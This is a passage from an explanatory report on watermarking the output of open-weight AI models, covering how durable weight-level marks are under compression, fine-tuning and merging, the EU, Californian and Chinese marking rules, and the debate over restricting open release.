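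The OpenStamp detector compares how likely the text is under the marked and the original model:

score = (1/T) Σₜ ln( p_marked(wordₜ) / p_original(wordₜ) )

A word with a probability of 36% in the marked model and 30% in the original adds ln 1.2, or 0.18, to the score. This test is sensitive, but its score, unlike that of GaussMark's test, has no known distribution for unmarked text, because the typical score depends on who or what wrote it. The developer has to set the threshold from sample texts, and a threshold that suits news articles may not suit student essays.

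On Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp caught at least 99.9% of 200-token texts at a perplexity of about 13.3 and a false positive rate of 1%. At similar perplexities, the scheme by Christ and colleagues caught about 87%, and GaussMark and the distilled mark caught 45% to 55%. These perplexities can't be compared with those in the MarkTune table because the two teams measured them differently.

Bakshi and colleagues describe OpenStamp's effect on quality as minimal, and on three standard benchmarks the accuracy of the watermarked Llama-2-7B was statistically indistinguishable from the original's. But perplexity rose by 15% for Olmo-3-7B, 16% for phi-4, 21% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48% for the small SmolLM2-1.7B, which suggests a larger effect. Higher perplexity may only mean less predictable wording, but the benchmarks could miss a decline in a model's prose because they mostly test whether it picks the right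 answer.

### What the developer has to keep secret

A closed provider that suspects someone has learned its watermark key can switch to a new one the same day, but the developer of an open model can't because it has no way to recall the copies people have downloaded.

The developer also has more to keep secret. In GaussMark, the key is the difference between the published and the original weights, so anyone who obtained the originals would have the key. Bakshi and colleagues make the same point about OpenStamp and propose that developers keep the original last layer private and offer detection as an online service. A single leak of the original weights would defeat the mark in every copy.

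A detected mark also proves less when the model is open. Gloaguen and colleagues don't consider forgery a fundamental problem for open models, because anyone with the weights can get the model to write harmful text with a genuine mark. The mark can show that some copy of the model probably helped produce a text, but not whose copy it was.

### Compressed models

Durability is how well a mark in the weights survives changes to the model, as distinct from changes to the text. It matters because people often modify open models before using them. Gloaguen and colleagues count almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads, as evidence of how common edited versions are. From the research literature and the site's popular models, they identified four common kinds of change:

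- quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer;
- pruning, which sets some weights to zero;
- fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen text;
- merging, which combines the weights of two or more models.

They then applied these changes to models carrying each existing weight-level mark, including the distilled marks and GaussMark. Most marks survived some of the changes, but none survived all, and the team concluded that no existing method was truly durable.

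Compression damages the watermark least. Bakshi and colleagues compressed watermarked versions of Llama-2-7B to 4 or 8 bits per weight and trained separate copies to follow instructions. They report the share of texts detected as watermarked at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Watermark | Unmodified | 4-bit | 8-bit | Instruction-trained, news text | Instruction-trained, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
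| Distilled green-list | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 84.6% | 85.4% | 84.2% | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Christ and colleagues | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |

Quantization probably weakens the watermark so little because rounding errors are unrelated to the key. They add a little noise to each weight but don't push the weights back towards their original values. Pruning weakens it somewhat more. When Xue and colleagues set half the weights to zero, detection of the distilled watermark fell from 95.6% to between 86% and 91%, depending on the pruning method, and detection of PRO's watermark fell from 99.0% to between 96% and 97%. All of these figures are at a 5% false positive rate.

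### Fine-tuned models

The last two columns of the table show a much larger problem. After instruction training, all four marks were still easy to detect when the model continued news articles, but much weaker when it answered instructions. The training is meant to make the model answer instructions, so the mark is weakest in the text the new model will mostly produce. Part of the difference may be because answers leave less choice of words than news stories do. The 9.0% for the distilled mark is a rough figure, since it varied widely among three runs.

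The instruction training was light. It made a single pass through one dataset and adjusted only small add-on matrices. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) tested more demanding fine-tuning in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a distilled green-list watermark, trained separate copies to specialise in German, mathematics or French, and measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

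| Version of the marked model | English text | German text | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 98.7% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| German specialist | 35.4% | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| Mathematics specialist | 34.9% | 41.4% | 21.4% |
| French specialist | 52.0% | 42.2% | 21.0% |

Although none of this training was intended to remove the watermark, the German-specialized model lost most of its watermark in German and also nearly two-thirds of its detectability in English.

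PRO prepares its mark for later changes to the model, but this helps only somewhat. After the model was trained on mathematics for 1,500 steps, PRO's detector caught 36.8% of texts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 23.1% for the distilled mark. Zhao and colleagues report that MarkTune's mark fades no faster than GaussMark's and remains substantially detectable after 1,500 steps because it starts out stronger.

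Longer texts can make up for much of the loss, as with paraphrased text. If scores are roughly normally distributed, PRO's detection rate would rise from 36.8% for 200-token texts to about 90% for 1,000-token texts.

### Merged models

Merging combines models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. People use it to join the skills of two specialized models or to restore abilities that a model lost during fine-tuning. Scharff and colleagues put the number of merged models on Hugging Face at more than 40,000.

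Averaging the weights of a GaussMark-watermarked Llama-3.1-8B equally with those of the unmarked original cut detection from about 89% to 34% at a 1% false positive rate. A detection rate of 89% implies a typical score of about 3.6. Equal averaging keeps only half of the secret change to the weights, which should halve the score to 1.8. Scores centred on 1.8 exceed the detection threshold of 2.33 about 29% of the time, which is close to the observed 34%. Distilled watermarks can lose even more, and detection of a distilled version of Aaronson's scheme fell from 88% to about 7%.

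Few ordinary users could perform that merge, because the developer is supposed to keep the original secret. Scharff and colleagues use it as an easy stand-in for the worst case, and it usually did more damage than the more realistic merges they tested.

They address this by simulating merging during distillation. At each training step, they average the model with its unmarked original in random proportions, measure how well the average reproduces the watermark, and adjust the model to improve that result. The version of Aaronson's scheme distilled this way kept a detection rate of about 88% after an equal merge. When the team merged a model specialized in German with one specialized in mathematics, the method raised detection of the green-list mark from 35% under standard distillation to 47% in English, from 22% to 70% in German, and from 8% to 53% in mathematics.

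The rehearsal doesn't protect the mark when a model is only fine-tuned. The German specialist's mark was detectable in 17% of German texts with rehearsal and 14% without. Adding the mark also makes the model perform worse. Perplexity on English text rose from 3.8 to 5.4 after standard distillation and to 5.7 after merge-resistant training. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 85.0% to 82.5% and 81.9% respectively, and accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 68.8% to about 67.5% with either kind of training. GaussMark raised perplexity only to 4.1, but it was far less durable.

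### Deliberate erasure

People make all these changes for reasons unrelated to the watermark. Someone who wants to erase it can choose changes for that purpose, combine several, and accept some loss of quality. Erasing it therefore can't be harder than the ordinary fine-tuning that removes most of the signal by accident.

The published tests of erasing these watermarks are fairly mild. Bakshi and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains a marked model on about 60 million tokens of ordinary web text. Every mark weakened, though OpenStamp's remained the most detectable. They also tested an attack that discards the altered layer and trains a new one. After 800 million tokens of training, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model, so the attack had ruined the writing. That result rules out one crude attack but is weak evidence about what a more skilful attacker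 could do.

A private detector gives the developer some protection, because an attacker who can't run it can't tell whether the erasure has worked. But one person who succeeds can publish the cleaned model, and others can then download it without knowing how to remove the watermark. Users who remove the mark from text instead have to do so for each new document.

### The "unremovable" watermark

Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, nobody can remove their watermark without ruining the model. Their scheme adds a random number to each word's bias, a constant that raises or lowers the word's score in every context. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and together they form the secret key. To check a text, the detector adds up the numbers for each distinct word in it. The total should be about zero for unmarked text and higher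 for marked text, which contains more of the words whose scores were raised.

The proof treats the biases as a point in a space with one dimension for each of the n words in the vocabulary. Marking moves that point a distance of about ε√n. An attacker sees where it ended up but not where it started. In a space with so many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that leads back, so a step of length L in a random direction covers only about L/√n of the way. To undo a move of ε√n by such steps, the attacker has to travel about εn. The exact theorem says that an attacker will almost certainly fail unless the total change exceeds

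εn / √(log₂ n)

For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this is about 57 times as far as the developer moved the biases. Under the theorem, a model moved that far counts as low-quality.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker doesn't know the original biases, and the marked biases are the best available guess at them.
- Distance from the original biases is a fair measure of lost quality.
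- For detection from text, the attacker changes only the biases in the last layer.
- The text contains enough different words, and the model had enough freedom in choosing them.

Christ and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume some limit on the attacker's knowledge, because someone who knew enough to train an equally good model could ignore the watermarked one. They argue informally that an attacker who succeeded with broader changes could use the result to find suitable changes to the biases alone, but they leave the proof to later work.

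Current models don't meet the first assumption. Xue and colleagues point out that the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models have no biases in their last layer. A developer would have to add them, and a user could see this change to the model's structure and undo it. The user wouldn't have to guess the original values, because a missing bias is the same as a bias of zero. For this reason, Gloaguen and colleagues don't regard the scheme as durable on current architectures. It still did about as well as OpenStamp on the answers of instruction-trained models, so it can survive accidental damage, but it offers little resistance to someone who looks for it.

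Another weakness is that the boosts never change with context. Bakshi and colleagues compare this to using one green list for every word, a type of scheme that earlier researchers reverse-engineered.

Even on a model that has the right structure, the guarantee is weak for texts of ordinary length. Christ and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B with responses of about 300 tokens. In theory, the chance of missing a marked text is at most exp(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of different words. With ε at 0.3 and 100 different words, that bound is 44%, and most of the responses had fewer than 100. A larger ε gives a stronger mark, and detection reached at least 80% once ε was 0.5 or more. But large values of ε also made the model repeat itself, which left fewer different words to count.

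The team tested removal by adding more random noise to the biases. With ε at 1 and the added noise twice as strong as the watermark, the detector still caught at least half the responses, but another model scored the text's quality at zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text. This supports the theorem for an attacker who changes the biases at random, but a determined attacker would use whatever is known about the model.

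### Small models and models already released

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, while the leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. Many of the test models were also old at the time. OPT dates from 2022, and Llama 2, a main test model for OpenStamp in August 2026, dates from 2023. Scharff and colleagues consider it conceptually straightforward to apply their training to larger models, but they haven't done so.

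Larger models could be easier or harder to watermark. The theory behind GaussMark suggests that a larger model has more weights in which to hide a signal, but better models also tend to leave less choice between words, as Phi-3.5-Mini did. Watermarks are even harder to detect in code. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, OpenStamp's detector caught 92% of Python samples from Llama-2-7B and 84% from Mistral-7B, while GaussMark's caught 29% and 19%, respectively.

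Improvements in these methods cannot add watermarks to open models that people have already downloaded. A developer can publish a marked version of an old model, but users can keep the one they have. The unmarked weights would also reveal the secret that GaussMark and OpenStamp depend on, and Bakshi and colleagues say that OpenStamp doesn't work for models whose original weights are public. They released marked versions of four popular open models, but these can only serve as demonstrations because anyone can download the originals.

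Watermarks built into future models would mainly affect people who use a new release unmodified or compressed. That could be a large group, and it would include careless offenders. Old unmarked models will become less useful as newer ones overtake them, but probably only slowly for simple tasks such as writing scam e-mails.

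## What the law asks of openly released models

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer ensure that its output carries a mark. A law that still requires the mark has to put the duty on someone else or restrict the release. The European Union has mostly put the duty on companies that offer finished products. California also regulates licences and the websites that host models for download, and China has rules for people who post AI content online.

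### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video. They must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission treats these as two separate elements, so a provider that adds a watermark but offers no way to detect it doesn't comply. The marking and detection together must meet four requirements:

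- effectiveness: people can use the result to tell the system's output from other content;
- reliability: the detector identifies the output correctly under normal conditions, across everything the system produces;
- robustness: it still does so after common edits and deliberate attacks;
- interoperability: detection works across different providers' tools, whichever technique each of them uses.

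Providers have to meet these requirements only as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Commission adds that feasibility doesn't depend on a particular company's resources, and that providers don't have to use methods that are still experimental.

A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

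The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. The EU's AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). That grace period has only just ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so regulators have had very little time to act against older systems. Nobody has to go back and mark content generated before August 2.

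The grace period works well for a hosted service, where the provider can quickly add a watermark for every user. The developer of an openly released system can only publish a new version, which doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

### Systems and models

The AI Act's open-source exemption does not remove the duty to mark AI output. Article 2(12), in the consolidated text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or covered by Article 50. According to paragraph 23 of the European Commission's guidelines, providers of open-source systems therefore have to mark their output like any other provider.

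Under paragraph 24, a developer who releases a component (software, data or a model) for others to build into a system has no duty under Article 50, provided that the release isn't itself an AI system. This holds for closed models as well as open ones, because under paragraph 27, Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models. The Commission only encourages model developers to include marking, mainly because it would help the companies that build on their models.

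This line makes technical sense. Whoever supplies the program that runs the weights can add a watermark to the output quite easily, whereas the developer of the weights would have to use one of the less durable methods described in the previous section.

The line between model and system is harder to apply to releases that contain both, such as Stable Diffusion's weights with their watermarking script. Paragraph 24 excludes only components that do not constitute a system "in part or in whole", so a regulator might well treat a similar bundle as a system. A developer who publishes only the weights faces much less legal risk. This gives developers a reason to leave out the ready-made program, and with it the watermark that careless users would have left on.

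The Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Once the same system also goes into service for other purposes, the provider has to comply. A university can state that its image generator is for research only, but it has little control over how people use a public download.

Another rule in the AI Omnibus took open release into account more directly. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, including general systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible safeguards, among them cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which both shape the weights. If people get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributes the system, and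 the recital names open-source releases as an example. So lawmakers were willing to ask for measures that remain in the weights after release when the harm was serious enough, although this ban, too, applies to systems.

### One set of weights in three pairs of hands

Suppose a developer in Paris publishes the weights of an image model and nothing else. A company in Lisbon uses them to build a poster-design app and sells it across the EU under its own name. A man in Vienna downloads the same weights and runs them on his own computer for fun.

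| Who | Machine-readable mark | Visible label on deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that only publishes weights | Encouraged | No duty |
| Company that sells the app | Required | Only for deepfakes it makes itself |
| Advertising agency that uses the app | The app's provider adds it | Required |
| Private person who uses the app | The app's provider adds it | No duty |
| Private person who runs the weights at home | Probably no duty for anyone | No duty |

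The Lisbon company is the provider of the app even though it didn't train the model, so it has to mark every picture and offer a way to detect the mark. If the Paris developer had built a watermark into the weights, the company could rely on that watermark but would still have to show that the result met the four requirements. If the company's own fine-tuning had erased the watermark, it would have to add another. These duties are not a heavy burden for a company that runs the app on its own servers.

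The man in Vienna benefits from an exclusion for people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's examples include someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The exclusion covers only users' duties, not providers'. If he made a deepfake for a family Christmas card with the Lisbon app, the company would still have to mark it. If he made a fake video of the mayor at home, with no such company involved, and posted it, probably nobody would have broken Article 50, though he might have broken other laws.

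Under the Act's definitions, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, a provider can be a natural person, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Read literally, this might make someone who assembles an image generator at home his own provider. But he would also have to put the system into service under his own name or trademark, which hardly describes a hobbyist and fits a business better. The Commission gives the example of an organisation that develops a chatbot for its own use. By the same reasoning, an advertising agency that built its own image generator on the Paris weights would probably have to mark the images it generated.

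People who modify models and share them are another borderline case. A company that trains an existing system further and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. But placing a system on the market means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A student who uploads a modified image generator for free, outside any business, may not be placing it on the market. Much of what people share on model-hosting sites could fall outside the duty for this reason or because it consists only of weights.

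The EU's AI Office supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise the Lisbon company in the worked example, because it uses someone else's model. A regulator can cover a great deal of output by checking one large closed provider, but if 500 companies build apps on the Paris weights, there are 500 providers to check. Providers like these will be the hardest for regulators to track, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found in 2025 that apps built on other companies' image models marked their pictures much less often than apps from companies running their own.

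### Whether an open system can meet the requirements

A developer who publishes a complete generator under an open licence must mark its output. The simplest way is to ship the program with its watermark switched on. Since any user can delete the few lines of code that add the watermark, a strict regulator could argue that the marking isn't robust.

The developer could reasonably argue that the robustness requirement fits changes to the content better than changes to the program that makes it. The European Commission defines robustness as the ability to recognise a system's output under varying conditions, including attacks. The Commission also judges feasibility within the "specific technical architecture and operational environment", and in an open release the user controls everything in that environment. Watermarks in the weights are an alternative, but they are still experimental and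 don't reliably survive fine-tuning. For now, marking that works by default is probably all the law can require.

This could change without new legislation, because providers have to keep up with the state of the art. If a durable watermark for weights became established practice, a developer would have a much weaker case for leaving it out of a new open system. The guidelines also don't bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 50(2) means.

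Open code also makes it hard to keep keys secret. A program that adds a keyed watermark on the user's computer has to contain the key, so anyone who looks for it can forge the mark. Signed metadata has the same weakness. Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, companies must keep their signing keys confidential except where the setting doesn't permit it, such as in software that runs locally. The exception is sensible because the alternative would be no metadata at all, but a signature made with a key that every user holds is poor evidence of where a file came from.

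### How the Code of Practice changed

Independent experts wrote the voluntary Code between November 2025 and June 2026. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in other ways. The guidelines suggest that these companies compare their measures with the Code's and expect more questions from regulators.

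The experts initially drafted much stricter terms for open models. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed that signatories releasing open-weight models or systems encode marks in the weights during training. The law firm Cooley's summary, *EU AI Act* (2025), noted that the draft did this despite the Act's exemptions for open-weight models.

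| Duty of signatories | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put marks in the weights of open models | Required | No such measure | No such measure |
| Build marking into models in general | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Forbid users to remove marks | Required, with no exception for open licences | Open licences need only alert users | Same, and for metadata only |
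| Provide detectors that work without a mark | Required for models that others can build on | Optional | Optional |

The drafters had doubts about weight-level marks from the start. Their glossary called such a mark's security inherently limited, because the key must "at least implicitly be shipped with the model". This is a little too pessimistic, since, for example, nobody can read GaussMark's key from the published weights alone. The bigger weakness is that further training wears the mark away.

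Three months later, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) dropped the measure. The chairs explain in the introduction that they had made voluntary the elements that went beyond the Act. They don't list these elements, but marks in open weights were almost certainly among them, since Article 50(2) applies to providers of systems and the measure also applied to model developers. The final Code says only that signatories who provide models "are encouraged" to add watermarking at the model level, and it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary.

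The EU gave up only limited protection when it dropped the measure in the first draft. The measure would have bound only companies that chose to sign, and a strict version might have deterred some of them. It would have done little about people who fine-tune a model or want to remove the watermark, but it would have covered careless home users, whom the final rules leave out.

A smaller change in the final text helps companies that build on open models. The second draft (Bontcheva and colleagues, March) would have let a signatory rely on another party's marking technique only if the supplier had also signed the Code. The final text drops this condition, so the Lisbon company could use a watermark from a developer that never signed, as long as it could show that the watermark worked.

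### Forbidding removal under an open licence

Under the first draft, signatories also had to prohibit users, in their terms of use or documentation, from removing or tampering with marks. This contradicts the principle of open source. Recital 102 of the AI Act, which the European Commission quotes, describes an open-source licence as one under which users can freely "access, use, modify and redistribute" the software. A licence that forbids users from modifying the software to remove marks is not fully open in that sense.

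The final Code resolves this conflict in favour of the licence. Signatories with ordinary terms must still prohibit the deliberate removal of metadata marks, with exceptions for purposes such as security audits. For systems and models under free and open-source licences, signatories need only tell users in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is best practice. The drafters acknowledge that nobody can guarantee downstream users will comply.

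The March version of the rule applied the prohibition and the alert to marks in general, but the June version covers only metadata, so a signatory doesn't have to mention watermarks at all. An open-source developer could include watermarking code in its program, say nothing about it, and still meet this part of the Code. Signatories do promise not to offer or advertise tools meant to get around the marks. That would stop a signatory from publishing a watermark remover, but it doesn't affect an outsider who uploads a copy of the model with the watermarking code removed.

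### The 200-token threshold

For text, the Code exempts "very short text" and requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). The March draft gave no number and exempted text in which a watermark couldn't be reliable. A fixed length limit is easier to check, and this one is statistically reasonable. In the earlier green-list example, a text with 65% green words needed about 178 words to pass a strict detection threshold.

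Most product reviews, social media comments and scam messages are shorter than that. A provider that watermarks through the sampler will usually mark short answers too, because the length of an answer isn't known when its first word is generated. The threshold mainly limits what regulators can require. It also prevents anyone from using the Code to demand marks on short mass-produced comments, which an investigator could have tested together.

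### Which open-weight developers have signed

By November 18, 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the Code, and 103 had signed the part on marking, according to the European Commission (2026). Several of the 103 are known for open-weight models, including Meta, Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have each released some open-weight models as well as closed ones, have also signed.

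DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not on the list. xAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, are not on it either. The list is still open, so any of them could join.

Whether a company has signed the Code has little bearing on its open weights. Meta can sign and still publish a new model without any mark in it, because marking at the model level is voluntary. A company that hasn't signed must still follow the law. If DeepSeek offers its chatbot on the EU market, it has to mark the chatbot's output, wherever it is headquartered. Neither DeepSeek nor Mistral has any marking obligation for the weights that people download. A company that doesn't sign mostly faces more paperwork and less certainty when a regulator asks how its own products comply.

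### California's licence rule

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, is meant to control what happens after a developer hands its system to others. In October 2025, AB 853 delayed its start from January to August 2, 2026, the same day the EU's duty begins. The act applies to companies whose generative AI system has more than a million monthly users and is publicly accessible in California. They must put a hidden disclosure, which may be metadata or a watermark, in images, video and audio, and provide a free detection tool. The disclosure duty doesn't cover text, so it doesn't affect models that only generate text.

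If such a company licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system capable of adding the disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled this capability, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The company owes $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

This works for a business deal between two companies but fits an open licence very badly. Many open models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which permanently and irrevocably grants permission to use and modify the work. A developer that has published an image model on those terms cannot revoke the licence and has no contract that obliges anyone to preserve the disclosure. If the law applies to that developer, it could comply only by choosing a more restrictive licence for its next model, such as Meta's Llama licence, which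 lets Meta end the agreement with a user who breaks its terms.

Even a revocable licence helps only if the developer knows whom to revoke it from. People who download an image model and delete the watermarking code at home don't report it. If the developer finds out, revoking the licence makes further use unlawful, but the model still works on the user's computer. The rule is likely to matter mostly for companies that publicly offer a modified model under their own name, because the developer can see what they are doing and they have something to lose.

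It is also unclear how many open developers the law applies to. The threshold is based on monthly visitors or users, and a developer can't count the people who run copies on their own machines. A small laboratory with a very popular model might have few visitors of its own.

AB 853 added a rule that applies regardless of licence. From January 1, 2027, a website that offers the source code or weights of generative AI systems for download may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. Because the definition includes weights, a developer can't avoid the rule by publishing them without a program. The EU's Article 50 has no equivalent. This rule could have a larger effect than the licence rule, since a handful of sites distribute most open models and a careless user is unlikely to look elsewhere.

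Much depends on the word "knowingly". Hugging Face hosts too many edited models for its staff to test by hand, and a site that waits for complaints may know about very few violations. It is also unclear how the rule applies to raw weights, which add no disclosure until software runs them. If a site may host only weights with a built-in watermark, it would have to remove nearly every open image model. If a watermarking script next to the weights is enough, the rule would change little, because users could ignore the script. Either way, the rule doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

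### China's labelling measures

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on September 1, 2025. They require companies that provide AI services to put visible labels on content that could mislead people and to add hidden labels to file metadata. The hidden label must identify the provider and give the content a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, so they are weaker than the EU's rules on the kind of mark that survives a screenshot.

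These duties build on earlier Chinese regulations for services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer that only publishes weights doesn't obviously provide such a service, so the result resembles the EU's. A company that runs DeepSeek's model as a public chatbot in China has to label the output. Someone who downloads the same weights in Vienna gets a model that doesn't label its output, and the Chinese measures don't apply to how they use it.

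China treats private users differently. People who post AI-generated content on an online platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The platform must also check uploads for hidden labels. If it finds none but detects other signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. The measures prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, or providing tools to do so.

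These rules do not require a developer to withdraw a licence, because the duty to declare arises when someone posts the content, whichever model made it. This is an advantage over California's approach for models already in circulation. A man in Shanghai who made the fake video of the mayor at home would have to declare it when he posted it, while the man in Vienna would not. But a person who means to deceive will not declare anything, and a file from an unmarked model contains no hidden label for the platform to find. The platform then has to rely on AI detectors that work without a key.

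## Whether open release should be limited for the sake of marking

Most of these laws let developers publish the weights of models whose output is unmarked, and some people think the laws shouldn't. Harris, a former Meta employee at the University of California, Berkeley, made one of the clearest cases for limits in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023). Harris wanted governments to pause new open-weight releases and set a deadline for robust watermarks and provenance records. After the deadline, providers would have to shut down any system that didn't meet these requirements, and sites such as Hugging Face would have to stop distributing noncompliant open models.

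The argument for limits has three premises:

- Marking protects the public only if most capable generators mark their output.
- Nobody can make open-weight models do this.
- Restricting their release would close enough of the gap to be worth what it costs.

Harris adds that open models weaken other companies' marks, because people can use them to reword marked text or remove marks from images. He wanted regulators to refuse approval to any system that people could use this way. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly every capable language model, since paraphrasing is an ordinary skill for them.

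### Whether marking needs most generators to take part

Marking does some good even when many generators leave it out. In the British fact checks, about a third of the items carried some kind of mark, although their makers could easily have found a tool that didn't add one.

Supporters of limits can reply that partial marking also does harm. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* warns that labels based on marks could make misinformation worse, by giving undue weight to fakes that escape detection and to real pictures used out of context. But the German experiment on implied authenticity suggests that this effect is fairly small, and that labels do more good than harm once they cover about a sixth of the fakes.

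The premise is much stronger for determined offenders, who need only one good unmarked generator, but they can find one without using an open-weight model. Of the 31 image services without a machine-readable mark in the 2025 survey, only eight were models or apps hosted on Hugging Face. Eleven used either their own company's model or another company's model through an API, and the other twelve didn't disclose whose model they used. The EU's marking duty now applies to services like these, so regulators can reduce the number of unmarked generators without restricting any release.

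### Whether open models can be made to mark

Developers can build a watermark into a model's weights, and it works well while people use the model unmodified, but ordinary fine-tuning wears it away. Harris conceded that he knew of no open developer with a robust watermark that users couldn't easily disable, but said this "does not mean that they should not try."

Harris also proposed that the pause end only when removing a model's safety features is not much cheaper than training a similar model from scratch. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes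 and cost tens of dollars. They were discussing tampering that makes a model easier to misuse, not the removal of watermarks, but 1,500 steps erased most of a watermark in some of the tests described earlier. If erasing a mark costs $60, it would have to become about 100,000 times more expensive to match the cost of training Llama 2. No existing mark comes close to that, so for now Harris's condition would amount to a ban.

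### What people would lose

Kapoor and colleagues list several benefits of open weights. Researchers need open weights to study how a model works internally and to repeat experiments later, since a company can retire a closed model. Watermark research depends on them too. Most of the tests of paraphrasing, refusals and durability in earlier sections used open models such as Llama and Qwen.

Open models also protect privacy, since a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Marks raise the separate privacy question of whether people have a right to produce content without attribution, which *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) leaves open. For example, a whistleblower who uses a model to disguise her writing style may not want the text to carry any trace of the model.

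Limiting open release would also reduce competition, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model, while many can adapt one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which openly favours open models, gives examples of local use. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava diseases on phones without a signal.

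Harris replies that governments could fund public computing infrastructure and require developers to give vetted researchers access to closed systems. This would preserve some of the research and competition, but it wouldn't help a farmer without a signal. Someone would also have to decide which researchers to admit. Kapoor and colleagues note that safety filters on closed models can also prevent legitimate studies, such as simulations of toxic speech.

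Withholding weights would end most of these uses, but requiring a mark would end few. The cassava model doesn't generate anything that could deceive people, so a sensible marking rule would exempt it. The Māori speech models could watermark their audio and still serve Māori speakers.

### Marginal risk

The main objection to limits is that unmarked models are already public, so one more changes little. Kapoor and colleagues developed this into a general method for judging marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. An analyst goes through six steps:

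1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies had not shown that the risk is high, though it could be.

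The objection is strong for marking, because a new release gives people no new ability to avoid marks. Anyone who wants an unmarked picture can still download an image model from 2022, and anyone who wants unmarked text can choose from thousands of models.

Supporters of limits have two good replies. One is that newer models produce more convincing content, so an offender who has to rely on an old model will fool fewer people. The other is that each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one. Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises the damage from fakes by less than 10% over what existing models allow. If ten successive releases each raise it by 5%, all of them pass, but the total damage rises by 63%.

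Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them for malicious tasks and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than models already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this baseline is "a moving target". They write that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

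The two sides are partly answering different questions. A single developer can reasonably ask what its own release would add, because its rivals will publish anyway. A government that can bind many developers should ask what all their releases together would add, compared with what was available on a fixed date. But then it matters how many developers the government can bind.

### How far open models trail closed ones

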